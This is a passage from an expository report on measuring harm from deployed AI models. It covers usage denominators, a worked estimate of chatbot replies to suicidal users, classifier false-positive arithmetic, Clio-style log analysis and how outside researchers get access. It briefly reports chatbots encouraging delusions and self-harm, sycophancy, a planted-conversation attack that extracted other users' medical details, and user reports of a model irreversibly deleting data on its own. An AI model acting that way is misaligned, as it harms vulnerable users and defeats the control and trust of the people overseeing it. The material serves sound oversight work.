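Counting exposure by capability is harder, because one conversation can use several. A nurse might paste in a letter in Spanish and ask the model to translate it, summarize it, and check whether two drugs it mentions interact. If an analyst files the conversation under its main purpose, the count omits the other two tasks.

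Suppose that 30 of every 100 conversations include a summary, but only 12 are mainly about summarising. Dividing reports of omissions by 12 instead of 30 makes the rate 2.5 times as high as it should be. The analyst should count every conversation that contains a summary, or preferably every summary, since a conversation with five summaries has five chances to leave out a medicine. Shares counted this way will add up to more than 100%, because the categories overlap.

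An application may also call the model three times to produce one discharge letter, once each to shorten the record, write the draft and check it. The host then counts three requests for one letter. The SORT question helps because it fixes the opportunity for harm in advance. If the subject is a patient who leaves with a letter, the exposure is the number of letters, which the hospital can probably count more easily than the host can.

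### Four tiers of evidence

Mengesha and colleagues sort estimates of harm and exposure into four tiers, according to how good the evidence is.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement from an authoritative source | Crash reports that self-driving companies must file |
| 2 | A combination of proxies, meaning partial or indirect measures | Mileage estimated from an industry association's totals and one company's announcements |
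| 3 | Experts' judgement of a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, for which public figures are too thin |
| 4 | Abstention | AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms |

An analyst starts at tier 1 and moves down only when the evidence is too weak for the current tier. The result gets the confidence level of the weaker of the two estimates, so the self-driving rate gets medium confidence because the crash data are excellent but the mileage is approximate. At tier 4 the analyst gives no estimate, either because the experts can't agree or because the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That limit is generous, since it allows an estimate of "between 1,000 and 100,000 people", which would be of little use to most hospital managers.

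Proxies can miss changes in how intensively people use a system. For police facial recognition, Mengesha and colleagues measured exposure as the share of US jurisdictions that use the technology. A study had found it in 54 of 268 cities in 2020, and they extended the trend to estimate 27% for 2024 and 32% for 2025 (range 25% to 56%). But this measure counts a city that runs ten searches the same as one that runs ten thousand, and police searches on one commercial system reportedly doubled in a single year. The researchers rightly declined to classify the trend.

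### Four trajectories

An analyst who has estimated harm and exposure for two periods can calculate the harm per use in each and see how harm and exposure have changed. Mengesha and colleagues name the four possible combinations of these changes.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: investigate urgently, and perhaps regulate | Mitigating: keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
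| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: protect the people still affected | Receding: continue as before |

A trend in exposure is often more reliable than the estimates behind it. If web traffic figures miss a third of all chatbot use in both years, both estimates are too low, but the growth rate between them is correct. The growth rate becomes wrong if the share of missed use changes, for example when people move from the website to a phone app that the traffic figures don't cover.

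The name "mitigating" can falsely reassure, because the number of people harmed can still grow quickly if exposure rises faster than the rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues point this out, and add that a harm concentrating at a high level may deserve attention before one escalating from almost nothing. Harm from a model that only its most attached users still choose could be concentrating.

### The self-harm case, step by step

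Mengesha and colleagues' main example is the earlier self-harm question of how many conversations include a chatbot encouraging an American user's suicidal thoughts or failing to discourage them. No public source gives that number, so they built a tier 2 estimate for 2024 and 2025.

One estimate of American chatbot use starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States. To include other chatbots, the estimate divides by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI sites, which fell from about 75% to 60%. The result is about 34 million American chatbot users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, with linear interpolation for the missing months.

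They then applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, which gives about 51,000 people a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. Adding up the months gives an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate the harm, they needed the share of these conversations in which the chatbot replied badly. Based on OpenAI's test results, they assumed this share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default), and 8% from October (after a further update).

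| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harm: conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

More conversations went wrong in 2025, but they made up a smaller share of all conversations, so the case counts as mitigating. Mengesha and colleagues print the last step as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the fraction should be 1.7/3, or about 0.57 with these rounded figures. This doesn't change the conclusion.

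### Where the estimate is weak

The harm per exposure depends mainly on the assumed shares of bad replies, which are the least secure numbers in the calculation. Harm is calculated by multiplying exposure by the assumed share, so dividing it by exposure returns that share. The 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed 60%, and the 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each part of the year. If the number of American users were wrong by half in both years, the rate would stay the same.

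These error rates come from conversations that OpenAI chose because its models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI warns that the "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much. The trend could still hold if ordinary conversations improved in the same proportion as the hard ones, but OpenAI's tests give different estimates of the improvement. In automated scoring, the share of replies that met its standard rose from 77% for the earlier GPT-5 to 91% for the October version, which roughly matches the assumed error rates of 20% and 8%. But when clinicians rated 630 answers, they found that the October version gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction.

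If the 8% is right and the clinicians' 52% applies, GPT-4o's share would be about 17% instead of 60%. With that figure, harm per exposure is 0.17 in 2024 and 0.14 in 2025, a fall of about 15% instead of 44%. This mixes results from two sets of tests, so it isn't a better estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on one assumption. The 60% also covers the first months of 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and OpenAI published no figures for earlier models.

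The estimate uses ChatGPT to represent every other chatbot, and by the end of 2025 the others accounted for about 40% of chatbot traffic. Character.AI, the largest of the companion platforms, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. These platforms are popular with teenagers, and most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have conversations about suicide.

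OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users who talk about suicide in a given week, so the yearly sums count weeks in which someone had at least one such conversation. A person who talked about suicide every day for a year would add 52 to the total, not 365. The "12 million conversations" in 2025 could come from 12 million people or from as few as 365,000. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge some of this double counting. They also apply one estimate from October 2025 to both years, although people who joined later may differ from earlier users.

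In a December 2025 survey, 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. This doubling in users is compatible with a tripling in conversations but doesn't confirm it.

Yearly totals hide changes within the year. On the paper's own inputs, undesired conversations peak at about 640,000 in July 2025 and drop to about 130,000 in December, roughly the level of January 2024. The same assumptions therefore support both "harm rose by 1.7 times" and "harm fell by four-fifths in five months". Mengesha and colleagues note that their method can't detect a spike that reverses within a period. It would completely miss the four-day GPT-4o update of April 2025.

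### Turning doubt into odds

Mengesha and colleagues express the uncertainty as odds. The analyst chooses an uncertainty factor for each of the four totals. For a total of 4 million, a factor of 2 means a 95% range from 2 million to 8 million. They chose 2 for both harm totals and 1.5 for both exposure totals, which they call rough estimates.

A program then draws many random values for each total and classifies every set of draws. It treats a change of less than about 5% as flat, and puts more weight on "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction. In this case, the rate falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The difference, about 68%, is the weight given to the named trajectories. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

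The odds depend heavily on the inputs. If GPT-4o's share is 17% and the uncertainty factors stay the same, the odds become about 13% mitigating, 78% unclassifiable and 8% escalating.

The program also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm total was calculated from the exposure total. An error in the number of American users would raise or lower both together and would not change the rate. Drawing them separately lets that error add uncertainty to the rate, while doubt about the reply shares enters only through a factor that somebody picked. An analyst using this method for a similar case should draw the exposure and the reply share, then multiply them to get the harm.

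### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfakes

Nobody counts deepfakes, the realistic fake images, videos and recordings of real people that AI tools can produce. In their study of deepfake incidents, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as the exposure. A star is a bookmark that a user adds to a project with one click. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use. Their regression assumes that, other things being equal, incidents rise in proportion to this total.

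Star counts are public, and no company can withhold them. But stars measure interest among programmers, and one person who never stars anything can make thousands of deepfakes. If stars doubled while use rose tenfold, harm per use would appear to rise fivefold even if it had stayed the same. Paid websites and phone apps that run their own software may not show up in the counts at all. News coverage of a tool probably also brings it stars, so the counts may reflect publicity as well as use.

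Abraham and colleagues also rescaled the total to run from 10 to 100. If the rescaling was linear, the index can grow at most tenfold. If the real total had grown a hundredfold, the rate at the end would look ten times too high compared with the start. The regression's curve for change over time would absorb part of a smooth error like this, but a rate calculated directly from the index would contain all of it.

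To test the proxy, they repeated the analysis with stars losing half their weight every 6, 12 and 24 months. The lasting rise in risk appeared each time, beginning between September 2021 and February 2022, so the speed of decay makes little difference. Because every run relied on the same eight projects, the test doesn't show that stars follow use.

In the last months of the series, from February to September 2025, there were 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the data. Yet the adjusted risk fell back almost to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really returned to normal or whether this was "simply the denominator outpacing the numerator". Stars are a reasonable guide to when the tools became widely available, but they are too indirect to show that deepfakes are becoming safer. It would be worth checking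 a second proxy, such as app downloads, before making that claim.

### Setting limits when nothing better exists

Even without a usable proxy, an analyst can often name a lowest and highest plausible value for each unknown and calculate the resulting range. Suppose a scheme has received 40 reports of a harm, the reporting rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and the application has had between 10 million and 100 million uses.

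$$\text{lowest} = \frac{40/0.10}{100 \text{ million}} = 4 \text{ per million} \qquad \text{highest} = \frac{40/0.001}{10 \text{ million}} = 4{,}000 \text{ per million}$$

The range, from 4 to 4,000 harms per million uses, is too wide to call an estimate, but it can still settle some decisions. If the hospital would accept no more than one such harm per million uses, the tool fails even at the low end of the range. If doctors working unaided cause the same harm 10,000 times per million, the tool does better even at the high end. The range is inconclusive only if the standard falls between 4 and 4,000.

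Knowing that there were exactly 30 million uses would narrow the range to between 13 and 1,333, still a hundredfold. An audit showing that staff report at least 1% of cases would narrow it to between 4 and 400 without any usage data. Either fact makes the range ten times narrower in this example, so the one that is cheaper to obtain should come first. For a single hospital, that may well be the count of uses.

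The extremes assume that both unknowns are at the ends of their ranges at once. If the two are independent and each range is a 95% range, symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the harm rate has a 95% range of about 10 to 1,650 per million. This range is narrower, but it depends on how well the analyst judged the original ranges, so publishing the extremes next to it is safer.

Mengesha and colleagues did something similar for investment scams that use deepfakes. They cite research from the US Federal Trade Commission suggesting that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The FBI received about 62,000 complaints in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency scam that it associates with AI-generated media, and multiplying by about 20 gives 1.24 million victims. But only about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that year mentioned AI, which would give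 about 90,000 victims. The 4.8% also comes from surveys done between 2005 and 2017, before deepfakes existed in their present form. Mengesha and colleagues judged the trend unclassifiable.

### Comparing observed cases with expected ones

Vaccine safety deals with a related problem. Millions of people receive a vaccine, and some will fall ill in the following weeks whatever the vaccine does. An observed-to-expected analysis compares the number of reported illnesses with the number that would occur by coincidence:

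$$\text{expected cases} = \text{people exposed} \times \text{usual yearly rate of the illness} \times \text{fraction of a year observed}$$

The usual rate comes from records such as hospital admissions, while the expected count in the information component comes from the other reports in the database.

Suppose a companion app has 2 million users, and in the general population 20 people in 100,000 have a first hospital admission for psychosis each year. Over 30 days, about 33 of the app's users would be admitted even if the app had no effect. If the scheme receives 12 reports of such admissions, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.36.

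A ratio below 1 is weak reassurance because people report only some cases. If they reported one admission in ten, the true number would be 120 and the ratio 3.6. If they reported fewer than 36% of the admissions (12 divided by 33), more users were admitted than coincidence would explain. Most people would guess that the reporting rate is lower than that for an illness with no obvious connection to the app. A ratio above 1 before correcting for unreported cases is a stronger warning, as long as the reports are genuine and the usual rate is right for these users.

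That last condition is difficult to meet for chatbots. People who are already distressed may be more likely to use a companion app. If the app's users have twice the usual risk, the expected number is 66, and the break-even reporting rate falls to 18%. Vaccine analysts reduce this problem by calculating expected cases separately for each age group and sex, but a usual rate for lonely people who talk to chatbots probably doesn't exist. Vaccine doses also have dates, so analysts can count illnesses in the six weeks after a dose, whereas someone who opens an app every day has no clear "before" and "after".

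Some AI errors, such as dropping a "not" from a summary, have no usual rate in the population because they arise only when a particular task is done. For these, the error rate of people doing the same task can serve as the comparison. If doctors omit a current medicine from 1% of the letters they write themselves, they would make 1,000 omissions in 100,000 letters. A hospital might receive 50 reports of such omissions in 100,000 AI letters. If its staff report less than 5% of the omissions, the AI has made more than 1,000 and is doing worse than the doctors.

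### What developers published in 2026

All these methods improve with better usage figures, and OpenAI has published some. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the share showing explicit signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people. But the update gives no new figure for that share, and OpenAI had already warned that its estimates might change.

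OpenAI's economists regularly release more detailed usage data through OpenAI Signals, where anyone can download it. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* tracks the share of messages from users aged 35 and over in 111 countries, up to June 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. An analyst studying a fault that affects only Spanish speakers could use this to estimate how many Spanish speakers use ChatGPT, which analysts previously had to guess.

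Most of the figures are shares or changes in shares, so an analyst has to combine them with a total from elsewhere before using them as denominators. Ages are self-reported. The monthly language figures include only people active in the seven days before the month begins, so they miss anyone who uses ChatGPT only in the middle of a month. The figures also exclude the many applications that other companies build on OpenAI's models. They exclude everyone under 18 as well, so they can't be used to estimate exposure for the group involved in most of the suicides that reached the news.

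Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could request to fill such gaps, including the volume of requests to a model by industry, region and intended use, such as therapy or screening job applicants. They say voluntary requests are more flexible than mandatory ones but depend on companies' goodwill. As a precedent, they mention that payment companies in Britain send aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics. A 2017 British law also allows that office to require businesses to answer its surveys. Until governments use powers like these for AI, outside researchers can turn to web traffic estimates and collections of conversations that users have donated. Donated conversations could help researchers estimate how often people ask for summaries, but donors may not be typical users.

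## Measuring harm from the developer's own logs

Outsiders have to estimate how much people use a model, but the company that runs it already has the records. It can take a random sample of 100,000 conversations, count those in which a harm occurs, and divide by 100,000 to get a rate that doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Deployers can do the same. A hospital that stores each patient's chart alongside the AI summary can check 1,000 summaries for missing medicines without waiting for a pharmacist to notice an omission.

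Drug safety monitoring similarly expanded from reports to records. A database of reports can't show how many people took a drug, so in 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for searching insurance claims and medical records. The system, Sentinel, leaves the records with the insurers and health care organisations that hold them. To count, for example, how many patients had a serious bleed within 30 days of starting each of two drugs, the FDA sends every organisation the same program. Each organisation runs it on its own records and returns totals. The FDA still uses reports because a claims record holds only what a doctor coded for payment, and an unexpected reaction may have no suitable code.

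Sentinel's records belong mainly to insurers and hospitals, which have little stake in whether a particular drug looks safe. An AI developer has a greater stake in what its logs show, because they record the use of its own product.

### How Clio groups conversations

Reading a large sample by hand is slow and exposes private conversations to staff. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built a system called Clio in which models do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

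1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then sorts them into groups.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
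5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary could identify a person, a small community or a particular organisation.

The system then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and narrow down to requests for help writing a dark comedy. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

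Clio can reveal subjects that nobody thought to look for. In a sample of a million conversations, one group concerned dreams, consciousness and altered states. An analyst investigating the "spiritual delusions" of spring 2025 might have started with a group like that, but its title gives only the subject, so it doesn't show whether anybody was harmed.

For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned.

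Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to test Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. They had a model score conversations for concerning content and looked for groups where the scores and the flags disagreed. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation, and wrongly flagged CV advice and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Grouping by capability should reveal faults like the translation gap. Because the test treated the model's scores as correct, it would have missed any error the model shared with the classifiers.

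### Why group sizes don't measure harm

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models), design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the Stanford group found that people were delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations it studied.

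Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) strongly advises against treating the size of a group called "uncritical sycophancy" as the rate of sycophancy. A model that must name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. The prompts also encourage it to describe harm clearly, so a reply that merely agrees with the user may end up under a severe label. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Each conversation goes into only one group, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude's consumer service cover several topics. The published accuracy figures come from sorting conversations by topic, not from judging Claude's behaviour.

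To measure rates, Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories, including an explicit option such as "nothing notable" when classifying harms. OpenAI has published rates of this general kind. According to The Decoder, besides the estimates for psychosis and suicidal planning, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence, and cautioned that the categories overlap. The percentages therefore shouldn't be added together. Outsiders can't easily check such systems. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested only Clio because other companies had not published enough detail about theirs, such as the prompts.

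### Most flags for a rare harm are wrong

Suppose a harm occurs in 0.15% of conversations, a figure borrowed from OpenAI's estimates for users, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It then flags 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the others. The table shows the results for 100,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 135 | 15 | 150 |
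| Harmless | 999 | 98,851 | 99,850 |
| Total | 1,134 | 98,866 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 1.13% of conversations, but only 12% of those are harmful, so reporting the flag rate as the harm rate would overstate harm more than sevenfold. The gap arises because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 666 to 1, not because the classifier is unusually bad. Wrongly flagging even 1% of the harmless ones produces far more flags than the harmful ones do.

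Rarer faults take more review to find. The lost negation occurs in one in 20,000 summaries, so a reviewer using the same classifier would read about 220 flagged summaries for each genuine error.

### Correcting the count by reading a sample

If reviewers read 300 of the 1,134 flagged conversations, chosen at random, and find that 36 are harmful, the estimated rate of harm that the classifier caught is

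$$1.134\% \times \frac{36}{300} = 0.136\%$$

with a 95% range of about 0.09% to 0.18%. Unlike the correction formula for miscoded reports, this method doesn't require knowing the classifier's specificity. With a harm this rare, the formula would give a negative rate if the analyst believed the specificity was 98.8% instead of 99%.

The 0.136% leaves out harmful conversations that the classifier missed, which are harder to find. Only 15 of the 98,866 unflagged conversations are harmful, so reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably find none. But finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a harmful share of up to about 0.3% among unflagged conversations, so the reviewers couldn't rule out a total above 0.4%. They would need to read about 15,000 to show that fewer than one unflagged conversation in 5,000 is harmful.

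Reports make it easier to check the classifier's sensitivity. If a scheme holds 50 verified reports with transcripts, the developer can run the classifier on them. If it flags only 30, its sensitivity is nearer 60% than 90%, and the estimate rises from 0.136% to about 0.23%. Even this may be too low, because people probably report blatant cases more often than subtle ones.

Reviewers can estimate a rate from a few hundred readings, but finding every person in danger requires checking every flag. At a million conversations a day, the classifier would flag about 11,300. Checking those at two minutes each would take 47 people working full time. In Kellogg and colleagues' two-tier scheme, automated checks run often and people review the flagged cases, but a model used as the judge needs validation and continuing oversight too. Reviewers should also read a small random sample of unflagged cases,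 because otherwise they will never see what the judge misses.

A second automated check can reduce the workload. If another classifier with the same error rates checked the 1,134 flags, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 131 conversations would remain and 92% of them would be harmful. Overall sensitivity would fall to 81%. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, since language models often make the same mistakes.

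### Testing for change after an update

A rise in flags after an update could mean more harm, or that the classifier makes more mistakes because of the new version's style. Doubling the harm would raise flags per 100,000 conversations from 1,134 to 1,267, while a drop in the classifier's specificity from 99% to 98.8% would raise them to 1,333 without any increase in harm.

Reading 300 flagged conversations from the week before the update and 300 from the week after would usually show whether harm had doubled or the classifier had become less accurate. If harm had doubled, about 21% of the later flags would be correct, up from 12%. If the classifier had become less accurate, the share would fall to about 10%. Without a classifier, reviewers would need to read more than 15,000 randomly chosen conversations from each week to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Reading only flagged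 conversations is unreliable if the update changes the form the harm takes, because the classifier may then miss more of it.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for tests of this kind, with stated error rates and as few expert judgements as possible. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for monitoring after release. Their proposals include using software to select cases for experts to label, and using substitutes for the true answer, such as billing codes.

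A model's performance can be tested against an earlier baseline, to see whether it has fallen by more than an agreed margin, or against a fixed minimum, regardless of its earlier level. Only a fixed minimum could have shown that GPT-4o was already too sycophantic before the April 2025 update.

Dolin and colleagues deal only with models that make predictions, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, and expressly exclude language models. Chat logs also violate their assumption that the cases within each period are independent, since one person may have hundreds of similar conversations. Sampling one conversation per person would fix this, but the result would describe users rather than conversations.

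### What logs and reports each miss

| Event | Would a report show it? | Would the developer's logs show it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a delusion that the user welcomes | Seldom, and usually through a relative | Yes, if the analysis covers the whole exchange |
| A note writer drops a medicine | Only if somebody notices | Yes, if the log holds the chart as well as the summary |
| The patient has a stroke five weeks later | Yes | No |
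| Hundreds of accounts produce spam together | Probably not | Yes |
| A harm occurs that nobody has defined | Yes, in the reporter's own words | Perhaps as an odd group, but no classifier will be looking for it |
| A disaster occurs once in a million conversations | Possibly | Probably not in a sample |

A sample of 250,000 conversations has only about a one-in-five chance of containing a one-in-a-million event. Even if the sample contained one, Clio's minimum group size would remove that event from a research run.

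Anthropic's research studies also exclude business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API, whose traffic would be most useful for pooling. Forty note writers and letting-agent tools built on one model would probably all use the API, so a fault they shared would not appear in the published results. For safety investigations, Anthropic does run Clio on some API traffic, but it excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data.

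Some traffic reaches the developer without its context. When someone asks a model to shorten a document, the developer may not know that a doctor will sign the result, or that a family doctor will rely on it. The developer sees none of the traffic when somebody downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately.

Deployers can fill some of these gaps. Finance.ua's *Anthropic представила інструменти, які дозволяють компаніям бачити, що саме вони отримують* describes reports that Anthropic introduced for its business customers in October 2026. An administrator picks a team and a period, and Claude groups a sample of the team's transcripts by task and lists points of failure, such as errors in calling other software. The reports are meant to help plan investment, so a hospital would still need its own check for omitted medicines.

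Checking messages one at a time also misses harm that builds up gradually, and OpenAI calls recognising such risk "a difficult, long-term challenge". The log doesn't record what happens after the last message, which may come out only through a report or in court. OpenAI says judges have grouped a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding.

### Who gets to look

A developer that holds all the logs decides which harms to count, how to define them and whether to publish the results. In Situational Intelligence's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026), the researcher Anka Reuel says of AI companies' usage reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Developers have an incentive to publish selectively because a high rate of harm could bring lawsuits, and Tamkin and colleagues themselves name competitive pressure as a reason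 companies withhold usage data.

Anthropic's pilot gave its partners independence in some respects. They chose their own questions and can publish findings that embarrass the company. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, details that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. But Anthropic chose the partners, paid for the runs and decided what to release. It altered or removed under 5% of the groups in each study, mainly those describing how users had evaded its safeguards. The partners never saw a conversation, so they couldn't check the model's judgements on the real data. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

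Sharing more would reduce users' privacy. Annamalai and colleagues planted conversations in their own copy of Clio to make its summaries reveal what another user had discussed. The targets were artificial medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's illness in up to 65% of cases, and when they were confident in an answer, they were nearly always right. The attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations.

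Anthropic had a laboratory at Imperial College London try for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published results, and it identified nobody. Anthropic considers attacks that use planted conversations impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling and most of the planted chats would miss the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Random sampling protects people more than either argument suggests, because if a study takes one conversation in 1,000, a particular person's conversation has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being included, whatever the attacker plants. A study of all traffic would not have that protection.

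Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which makes rare harms harder to see. With a minimum of 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000, a pattern must occur at least once in 5,000 conversations to appear. The lost negation would occur about 12 times, too few to be shown. Outside researchers therefore get the version of the tool least able to show rare harms, while the developer's safety staff can turn the minimum off.

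Ziosi and colleagues review proposals to make outside assessment of AI more independent. Public or pooled funding would stop developers from paying their own assessors, and a regulator could rotate assessors from an approved list. Assessors could also have a legal right to publish critical findings. To give outsiders access, some researchers propose secure enclaves, protected computing environments where they can examine sensitive material without taking it away.

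Anthropic has gone further with METR. On October 15, 2026, it announced that six METR employees had received access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of customer data, among other things. The arrangement depends on Anthropic's consent and covers its models and safety practices in general.

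For measuring harm, an arrangement closer to Sentinel would probably expose less. An outside body would define the harm and choose the classifier, and each developer would run it on a random sample of its traffic. Assessors would read some of the flagged and unflagged conversations inside the developer's systems, and only the totals would leave. Totals are also easier to protect than written summaries. If each person contributes at most one conversation, adding a random error of one or two to each total strictly limits what anyone could learn about an individual, and it would barely change a count of 1,134.

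## Checking a signal and acting on it

Whether a flag comes from reports or from a developer's logs, somebody has to find out whether the fault is real, what causes it and who can fix it. In drug safety, most flags turn out to need no action.

### What becomes of drug signals

The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025, and its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) lists what happened to them. About two-thirds of the signals came from screening the agency's database of reports, and most of the rest came from scientific papers.

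| Outcome by the end of 2025 | Signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 | 74.4% |
| Review still under way | 175 | 14.6% |
| Kept under watch | 99 | 8.2% |
| Assessed by the agency's safety committee | 33 | 2.7% |

The committee assessed 60 signals, including 27 that national regulators had validated. It recommended new product information for 26 of the 60 and considered routine monitoring enough for 12. One, about elderly people who needed hospital care after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review. The other 21 were still open.

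Signals that researchers publish themselves rarely get any follow-up. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, traced 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs, all from disproportionality analyses, and found no study that confirmed any of them. The closest to a test was a study of antivirals suspected of causing miscarriage, which found no link with adverse birth outcomes. The other 55 may be real or false, and some follow-up studies may be unfinished. Loke and colleagues point out that the data are free and an online calculator gives a result within seconds, whereas a proper study of patients takes far more work.

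Checking an AI model is easier than checking a drug in one respect, because an analyst can run the same document through the model a hundred times. Nobody can give a patient the same drug again under identical conditions to see whether she has another stroke.

### Reading the cases

In the invented example, model M has 24 reports of omissions from summaries, compared with 60 for all other models, and the ROR is 3.06. The analysts start by reading the 24 reports. Three are duplicates that the matching program missed, and two come from an application that had switched to another model a week earlier. For a sixth, the log records that the draft listed the medicine and a doctor deleted it. Removing these six leaves 18 reports.

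With only those corrections, the ROR falls to about 2.3. But the other models' reports will contain similar mistakes, and correcting only M's reports biases the comparison in M's favour. The analysts therefore also read the other 60, remove ten, and add the two they had wrongly filed under M. The ROR is now 2.65, with an interval from 1.54 to 4.55, so the usual rule still flags omissions.

This clean-up is routine work in drug safety. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates.

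Reading the 18 cases also suggests what triggers the fault. In 13 of them, the lost item had been withdrawn and later reinstated. Several patients had stopped a blood thinner before an operation and restarted it afterwards. In one lease, an amendment deleted the break clause and a later amendment restored it. Fifteen of the 18 cases happened in the three months after June 1, when the developer updated M.

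Artefacts sometimes deserve action too. In one drug signal from 2025, the cancer drug enzalutamide interfered with a laboratory test and made blood levels of digoxin, a heart drug, appear too high. The committee still recommended changing the product information, presumably because a doctor who trusted the reading might cut the digoxin dose.

### Which flags to check first

The number of reports is a poor guide to urgency. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* describes a wave of complaints in July 2026 about a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a redesigned desktop app. Users ran out of their allowance quickly and couldn't find their chats. Only two reports claimed that the model had irreversibly deleted data on its own, but they should come first. OpenAI's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, had already described a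 comparable case, which made the two reports more believable.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose ranking findings by severity, with severity depending on who is affected. For example, they would escalate after a single serious incident if the person affected has trouble judging what an AI system is and can do but still makes high-stakes decisions. That describes some older people, who often manage their own money and medical care. Many incidents that affect less vulnerable people would not trigger escalation. Nobody has tested the proposal, and it sets no numerical weights.

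Ranking by severity alone would put faults like the lost negation near the bottom of the list, and Williams and Scurrell also want regulators to add up low-severity signals. The simplest way to handle both severe cases and repeated minor ones is to keep two queues. One takes any credible report of death, serious injury or irreversible loss, even if it is the only one. The other takes patterns, ranked by the lower limit of the ratio and by how severe the typical case is. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no standard way to classify AI incidents for triage, so two schemes may rank the same fault differently.

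M's omissions belong in both queues, since one of the 18 cases involved a stroke.

### Reproducing the failure

The hospital first reruns the original records inside its own system. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so one clean rerun proves little. If a record triggers the omission one time in 20, there is a 36% chance that the omission won't appear in 20 reruns, and about a 5% chance that it won't appear in 60.

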